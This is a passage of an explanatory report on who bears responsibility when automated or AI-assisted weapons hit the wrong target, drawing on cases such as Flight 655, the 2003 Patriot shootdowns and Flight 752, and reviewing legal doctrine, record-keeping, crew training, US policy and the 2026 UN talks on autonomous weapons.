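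Attackers also have a duty to take feasible precautions, including doing what they can to verify the target. An army that has a recent photograph of a building and doesn't look at it may well breach this duty. But Bo and colleagues point out that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, although a court may treat it as evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians. It is also unclear what an attacker has to verify when an autonomous weapon will choose among several objects after launch.

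They describe similar uncertainty about a person who could have stopped an attack but did not. Some national laws treat such a failure as a crime, but the states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule. A supervisor who watches an automatic weapon turn towards a bus and does not press the abort button might therefore be guilty in one country but not in another.

In criminal law, command responsibility makes commanders answerable for crimes by subordinates under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not apply to a wrong engagement unless a human subordinate committed one. A US Army regulation makes commanders responsible more broadly, for everything their units do or fail to do, but this is a rule of military management.

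None of these rules about attacks on civilians covers friendly fire. The crew that shot down the Tornado killed two members of an allied air force, and any case against them would have fallen under military discipline or national criminal law.

### When the state answers

A state is responsible for breaches of international law by its soldiers and officials, whichever of them made the mistake and even if no individual is found guilty. State responsibility therefore suits cases in which many people contributed to the error. A court could find that the United States had failed to verify the target in Minab without deciding whether the database staff, the analysts or the approving officer were most at fault.

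The relatives' government would still have to prove a breach, and not every wrong engagement breaks the law. Bo and colleagues write that it can be difficult to establish whether unintended harm is unlawful. It probably isn't if the attackers took every feasible precaution. There may also be no court to hear the case, because the International Court of Justice has jurisdiction only if both states consent.

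The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof wants states to pay for harm caused by autonomous weapons even if nobody is at fault. In *War Torts* (2016), she argues that such a weapon could sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would be criminally liable. She compares the problem to industrial accidents, which led courts to develop modern tort law, the law of compensation for harm. Under tort law, a factory owner may have to pay for damage from a dangerous activity, however careful the owner was. Crootof (2022) extends the proposal to all weapons, because no one is currently liable for unintended harm from a lawful attack.

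No-fault liability would spare families from having to prove what happened inside a classified system and give governments a financial reason to buy weapons that make fewer mistakes. Human Rights Watch (2015) objects that compensation alone would not be accountability, since nobody would have to admit a wrong or face punishment.

The sums may also be too small to change a rich state's behaviour. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed on Flight 655. The families received $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each other victim. At the lower rate, compensation for the 157 deaths in Minab would total about $24 million, which is trivial next to the cost of the war.

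The 1996 settlement was a limited precedent for Crootof's idea. The United States paid without admitting legal liability, and Iran dropped the case it had brought at the International Court of Justice, so the court never decided whether the attack was unlawful. But the families waited almost eight years, and the payment depended on negotiations between two hostile governments, whereas Crootof's scheme would make payment an obligation.

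### Whether blame falls on the nearest operator

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers. *Meaningful human command* applies the idea to soldiers, distinguishing a "bad apple", who deliberately breaks the rules, from a "cooked" apple, a sane and capable soldier who takes the blame for a failure in a complex information environment.

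The table compares this claim with what followed five well-known cases.

| Case | Who faced action | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | Nobody | No discipline |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | An officer on the radar plane and a fighter pilot | Acquittal of the officer; charges against the pilot dropped |
| F/A-18 over Iraq, 2003 | Patriot tactical director | Army board recommended a reprimand |
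| Flight 752, 2020 | Ten members of Iran's armed forces | Prison sentences of one to 13 years |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Not disclosed | Unspecified "accountability actions" |

The Patriot case fits Elish's claim best. According to Hawley, an Army board wanted a general to reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the missiles after launch, because it thought there had been enough evidence at the time to justify aborting them. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, the tendency to see a mistake as obvious once its result is known. He considered the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and their commanders had encouraged them to trust the system. He does not say whether the director was reprimanded.

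The objection is persuasive about the missed abort, since the director had only seconds and the display still showed a missile. It is less persuasive about the order to ready the launchers, because the director had some control over that order and should have known which mode the batteries were in. Even so, reprimanding only the director would have left out the people who shortened the training and accepted software with known faults.

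The people closest to a wrong engagement are not always punished for it. In the Vincennes case, the captain and several sailors made serious mistakes even though the data on their screens was correct. The state paid compensation, but the Navy disciplined nobody. Captain Rogers later received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, for his service in command of the ship.

After the Black Hawk shootdown, prosecutors concentrated on people close to the event. The Air Force dropped 26 charges of negligent homicide against one of the two fighter pilots. In 1995, a court-martial acquitted Captain Jim Wang, who had led a team of controllers on the radar plane, of dereliction of duty. The Air Force later barred both pilots, Wang and others from flying duties for at least three years, after its chief of staff reviewed the case. Professional penalties require less proof than a conviction, so Wang's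 acquittal did not protect him from them.

Iran punished people near the bottom of the chain of command most severely. In 2023 a military court sentenced the commander of the missile unit that shot down Flight 752 to 13 years in prison. Many relatives rejected the trial, saying it protected senior officials, including those who had left the airspace open. If the official account is right that the commander fired without permission, he is a poor example of Elish's powerless operator. In contrast, an Ontario court found in 2021 that the shootdown was an intentional act of terrorism. It awarded 107 million Canadian dollars to relatives of six victims. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain brought a case against Iran at the International Court of Justice in 2023.

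The Gettysburg case shows how little the public may learn about who is held responsible. In December 2025, U.S. Fleet Forces Command announced that the Navy had taken "appropriate accountability actions" over four incidents in the Harry S. Truman carrier strike group, including the shootdown. It did not say what the actions were or who had faced them, except that the Navy had removed the carrier's captain after a collision with a merchant ship. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Navy held only the cruiser's captain responsible for the shootdown or also those who had cut the joint training and left the faulty IFF in service.

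These five cases suggest that punishment is uncommon after a mistaken shot, and that when an armed force tries to hold someone responsible, it usually starts with the people nearest the weapon. Five cases are too few to show how often operators take the blame for a system's faults.

### The records an inquiry would need

Investigators can divide responsibility fairly only if they know what each person could see, and when. AI systems could make this easier. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, while software can record the information it processed and the options it rejected. Bo and colleagues agree that digital logs could help trace an attack back to particular people, but warn that investigators may be unable to explain why an AI system reached a given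 result.

| What the inquiry needs to know | Record | Whose responsibility it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| What the approver could see | A copy of the screen, with the label, the confidence score and the date of each image | Approver, display designer |
| How long the review took | Times at which the recommendation appeared, each file was opened and the approval was given | Approver, commander who set the pace |
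| What the machine did by itself | Mode, software version, threshold and any change of target | Commander, developer |
| Who knew about the fault | Test reports and warnings, with a list of who received them | Developer, buyer, trainer |
| Who accepted the risk | The order, with the permitted area, time and targets and the expected error rate | Commander |

A confidence score is useful only with a record of how often targets given that score were correct. Suppose an officer approved a target with a displayed confidence of 95%. If 95% of earlier targets with that score were correct, the officer knowingly accepted a one in 20 risk of error. If only 70% were correct, the officer was misled about the risk, and the people who tested the system bear more responsibility.

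Review times can also mislead, because a very short final approval may follow hours of work by an analyst, so the log has to cover everyone who handled the target. Even then, it cannot show whether a person who had an image open for ten minutes was paying attention to it.

Someone outside the unit also has to be able to read the records. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft calls for armed forces to disclose how their algorithms worked in a strike, and for independent investigators with binding rights of access, as in aviation. Armed forces would object that an enemy could exploit such details, but investigators could examine them in secret and publish only their findings.

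Detailed logs could make Elish's problem worse if they cover only the operator. Software can record every click in the minute before a shot, whereas a decision to shorten a training course may be recorded only in the notes of a meeting years earlier. Investigators who relied on the software's log would learn exactly when the operator pressed the button but very little about why the operator trusted the label.

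## Design, training and legal measures that keep human judgement effective

Most proposals for helping crews catch a machine's mistakes came from accident inquiries. An inquiry can show that a missing altitude display mattered in one shootdown, but not how many mistakes a better display would prevent. Few published experiments test a single change on trained crews. The case for most of these measures therefore rests on accidents, arithmetic and research on other kinds of automation.

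### Helping the operator doubt the right label

Operators can use the confidence score shown with each recommendation to decide which ones to check first. Suppose software recommends 100 targets, 80 with a confidence of 99% and 20 with a confidence of 80%. If the scores are accurate, the first group contains 0.8 wrong targets on average and the second contains four. Operators who check only the second group can find up to four of the 4.8 expected errors in a fifth of the time needed to check all 100 targets.

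The scores may not be accurate, because they depend on the base rate, which is the share of tracks that are hostile. Software set up for a mass raid in which half of all tracks are hostile might give a track a confidence of 90%. If only one track in 1,000 is hostile, the same evidence makes that track about 0.9% likely to be an attacker. Operators also can't tell from a score when a harmless aircraft happens to fit the criteria well, as the Tornado did.

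People respond to claims about reliability, even unfounded ones, as the West Point cadets did in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues. Officers would probably respond to a confidence score too, whether or not it was right, but their response would not show that the score reduces false engagements.

Showing operators raw sensor data beside the system's label helps when the label is wrong but the measurements are right. In 2003, the officers of one Patriot battery used flight data to decide to hold fire. Another crew had no time to open the separate tab that showed the target's speed. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, add a longer-term reason for showing the data. They cite the psychologist Gary Klein's argument that software that filters information hides the clues experts use and keeps beginners from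 learning them.

Reading a speed next to a symbol takes a second or two, but the operator still has to look. Hawley and colleagues also cite a 2002 study in which people checked the underlying information less carefully when the automation offered them a decision. On the Vincennes, the main air-defence adviser had the correct altitude in front of him and did not read it. More warnings can make things worse. Kahn and colleagues write that a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, to see what was happening. They also describe Tesla's 2023 recall of two million cars to add alerts for inattentive drivers. Drivers could ignore the new safety features, and regulators opened another investigation four months later.

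A third idea is to have the operator record an identification before seeing the machine's, so that the machine's cannot influence it. Participants in the two main experiments on targeting advice did this and still followed wrong advice, so the procedure doesn't eliminate automation bias. The experiments can't show whether it reduces the bias, because neither included a group that saw the advice first.

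People who record a judgement before seeing the software's label must do the whole identification themselves, which is impossible when a missile is seconds away and slow for a long target list. A targeting cell could use this method on a sample. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day, analysts could judge 100 of them without seeing its labels, which would take about 17 hours of work at ten minutes each. If 5% of the software's proposals are wrong, the sample would contain about five errors. Finding them would alert commanders to the problem but leave about 45 other errors for the ordinary review.

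### Controls, automatic modes and safe corridors

In the F/A-18 shootdown, an order to ready the launchers also released the missiles, because the computer was still in automatic mode. With separate controls for readying and firing, the missiles would not have launched without a second, deliberate action. This is only one accident, but the fault is clear, and separate controls would cause little delay if crews ready their launchers before a threat appears. If crews have to ready and fire under attack, an extra two seconds would use up half of the four seconds left for checking in the earlier example of a fast missile.

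Designers also need to watch real crews use the controls. Kahn and colleagues report that, after two fatal crashes and a near miss involving Boeing's 737 Max, US investigators found that the pilots had responded differently from one another and not as Boeing had assumed. Patriot's standby rule similarly depended on everyone remembering which mode the batteries were in.

Limiting automatic mode addresses the base-rate problem by letting the machine fire alone only where most of what it flags is hostile. A limit by type of threat fails if the target is mislabelled, as the F/A-18 was, but a limit by area does not depend on the label. Suppose 90% of friendly jets return through a lane that covers a tenth of a battery's sector. Switching off automatic fire in that lane prevents the machine from firing on those jets without a person's approval. If attackers come evenly from all directions, firing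 on a tenth of them will also require approval, which will cause delay and missed shots. No public trial has measured this trade-off between protecting friendly jets and stopping attackers.

The safe corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended work only if the crew or the software takes them into account when judging a track. The Tornado was following the published procedure for its return, and Iran Air Flight 655 was inside its air corridor. Flying a corridor also takes pilots longer, about two minutes for a 30-kilometre detour at 250 metres per second. An enemy who learns the route can fly along it too.

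### Training with a machine that is wrong

Crews who have only seen the computer succeed cannot learn when to doubt it. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot training to include confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues describe the aim as trust that varies with the situation. An operator might accept the computer's label for a steep, fast track but question it when several radars are working close together.

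Some evidence supports this approach. One study they cite found that people who know beforehand how and why imperfect automation fails can manage it, though an aid that is right less than 75% of the time is worse than none. But they doubt that even well-prepared operators could always tell when to distrust the machine, and they call for much more research. Training on past accidents, such as the false missiles of 2003, may also teach trainees to spot those particular faults and treat them as routine without making them any better at recognising new ones.

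Learning this kind of judgement takes time. Hawley and colleagues compared how long different organisations took to qualify a beginner:

| Job | Time to qualify, as of 2006 |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months, including time in a unit |
| US air traffic controller for en-route flights | 28–40 months |

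More than half of the classroom course for US enlisted operators covered maintenance. Israeli operators took regular practical exams after qualifying and came off alert duty if they failed. This comparison cannot show how many false engagements longer training would prevent, because it does not include error rates and Israel also chose its officers from its best sergeants.

Holding more training sessions is not enough to keep human judgement effective. In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) report watching a unit prepare to test the software meant to correct Patriot's faults. The soldiers completed the scheduled training events but did not reach the performance goals.

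Instructors also need to know where the system fails. ARI proposes that Congress require a standard document for each military AI system before the Pentagon signs a contract. It would list the tests performed, the training data, known failures and suitable uses. Patriot instructors could have learned from such a document about the misclassified tracks that testers had already seen. It would not have covered faults that appeared only when many radars operated together in Iraq.

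### Why the Army and Navy relied on similar machines differently

Army crews relied more on Patriot's automation than Navy crews did on Aegis's, a difference Kahn and colleagues attribute largely to doctrine, staffing and training. Patriot's default mode, its crews' fixed drills and its reputation from the 1991 Gulf War all encouraged trust in the computer. Army guidance also stressed how little time a ballistic missile leaves for a decision. The Navy shared identification among several sailors and told them that their training was "a never-ending process".

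After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy spent more than ten years studying how crews make decisions, according to Hawley and Mares. It concluded that good displays cannot make up for a lack of expertise, and that sailors should practise unfamiliar situations as a team as well as individually.

The comparison is limited because the Army had reason to rely more on automation if its crews expected faster threats, and because a warship carries more people than can fit in a Patriot battery's control van. The Navy's approach also did not protect it permanently, since investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown found too much reliance on the ship's technology there too.

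Still, the contrast suggests that commanders should choose the default mode for the traffic a crew will face, and review it when the traffic changes. It is weaker evidence of how many people a crew needs. Israel put three officers in a Patriot control station, but when the US Army tested a larger team at battalion headquarters in 2006, simulated fratricides still occurred. An extra person is most useful with a source of information the others lack, such as the flight plan or a radio link to the aircraft.

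### What US policy requires

Under Directive 3000.09, the people who command or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version also requires realistic testing, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Patriot's 2003 standby rule would have been hard to reconcile with the requirement for clear switching procedures. A weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, break off the engagement or obtain further instructions.

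US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts several kinds, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against very fast or very large attacks.

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, set a minimum time for a decision or list the evidence an operator must see. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so a commander's judgement about where and when to launch a weapon may be enough to comply. This flexibility lets one policy cover both a ship's gun and a drone that searches for targets, but it makes a breach hard to prove.

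The wording may change. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive, but the Pentagon had not published a new version by late September, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Washington Post reporting.

A company can also try to limit how its products are used. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). ARI says the Pentagon aims to preserve the model's full capabilities.

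A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The dispute is about who may set the limits, and it provides no evidence on whether they would reduce targeting errors.

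### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

In 2023 the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which is not legally binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. The declaration calls for training people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. This call covers software that only gives advice, such as Maven, as well as weapons.

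The UN talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), are narrower. A group of government experts (GGE) there drafted a "rolling text" on lethal autonomous weapons. The table compares the declaration with the later stages of the talks.

| Document | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Training that covers the limits of AI and automation bias | None |
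| UN draft, August 2026 | Human judgement and control; predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons | None; a possible basis for a treaty |
| UN experts' text, September 2026 | As in the draft, but without predictability, reliability or human review of targets that AI selects | None |
| UN review conference, November 2026 | Work on an unspecified "instrument" by 2028 | Undecided |

States disagree about whether they need new law. Russia and the United States argue that existing humanitarian law is enough, ThePrint reports, while others see a gap because that law places duties on states and people, not machines. This gap is easy to overstate because people still launch the weapon, but existing law does not specify how much time or information a person needs to make a proper decision, and a new agreement could.

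They also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes concerns that the word "identify" would narrow the definition. It could exclude, for example, a drone that selects and attacks any source of heat without working out what it is. A system that recommends engagements would probably fall outside the definition either way, because a person approves the attack.

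Human Rights Watch objected in January, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), that the requirement for predictability had disappeared from the text. The requirement was back by August, and a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) linked it to the ban on indiscriminate attacks, because an attacker who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects cannot limit them.

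US and Russian diplomats then had it removed in September, during a closed session that lasted about 15 hours, according to InternetUA. The two countries' delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the US and Russia also cut a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI before a strike. Both accounts rely on The Washington Post, whose sources were documents it had seen and three people familiar with the talks.

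Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiating from the text as it stood before those cuts, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, a majority. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

The review conference ended on November 21 without a commitment to binding rules. Members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the draft at about 2 a.m. still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by 3:30. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News confirms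 the final wording.

After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen that month, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included this. In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Neither phrase specifies whether a person must approve each attack or only decide to launch the weapon.

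### Whether required approval would have prevented the known errors

The table applies a simple rule, that a person must approve each attack, to the best-known errors.

| Case | Did a person order or approve the attack? | Would the rule have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | Yes | No |
| USS Jarrett's gun hits USS Missouri, 1991 | No, the gun was in automatic mode | Possibly |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Yes | No |
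| Tornado, 2003 | Very probably | No |
| F/A-18 over Iraq, 2003 | Not knowingly, on most accounts | Possibly |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Yes, reportedly without permission | No, the operator broke a similar rule |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Yes | No |
| School in Minab, 2026 | Probably | No |
| Petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Only before launch | Doubtful, since people had chosen the site |

In six of the nine cases, a person ordered or approved the attack, or probably did. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. They do not say which incidents, but this strengthens the case for counting the Tornado among the six. In the F/A-18 case, the operators were so sure they had detected a missile that they might well have approved the shot.

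These cases show that requiring human approval is too weak a safeguard by itself, but not that it is useless. Most weapons already need approval, so most errors will involve it, and the mistakes that a person stopped rarely reach an inquiry. A minimum decision time would not have been enough either. ARI's proposed five seconds would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because the RAF board estimated that the battery already had about a minute to decide.

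A rule requiring the approver to check at least one source that did not contribute to the machine's label would have addressed more of these errors. For the Tornado and the jets near the USS Gettysburg, that source could have been the schedule of returning aircraft, and for the school in Minab, a recent satellite image. The school was a fixed site, so the approver could have taken the few minutes needed to check the image. A Patriot crew would have time to check the schedule only if it was already on their display.
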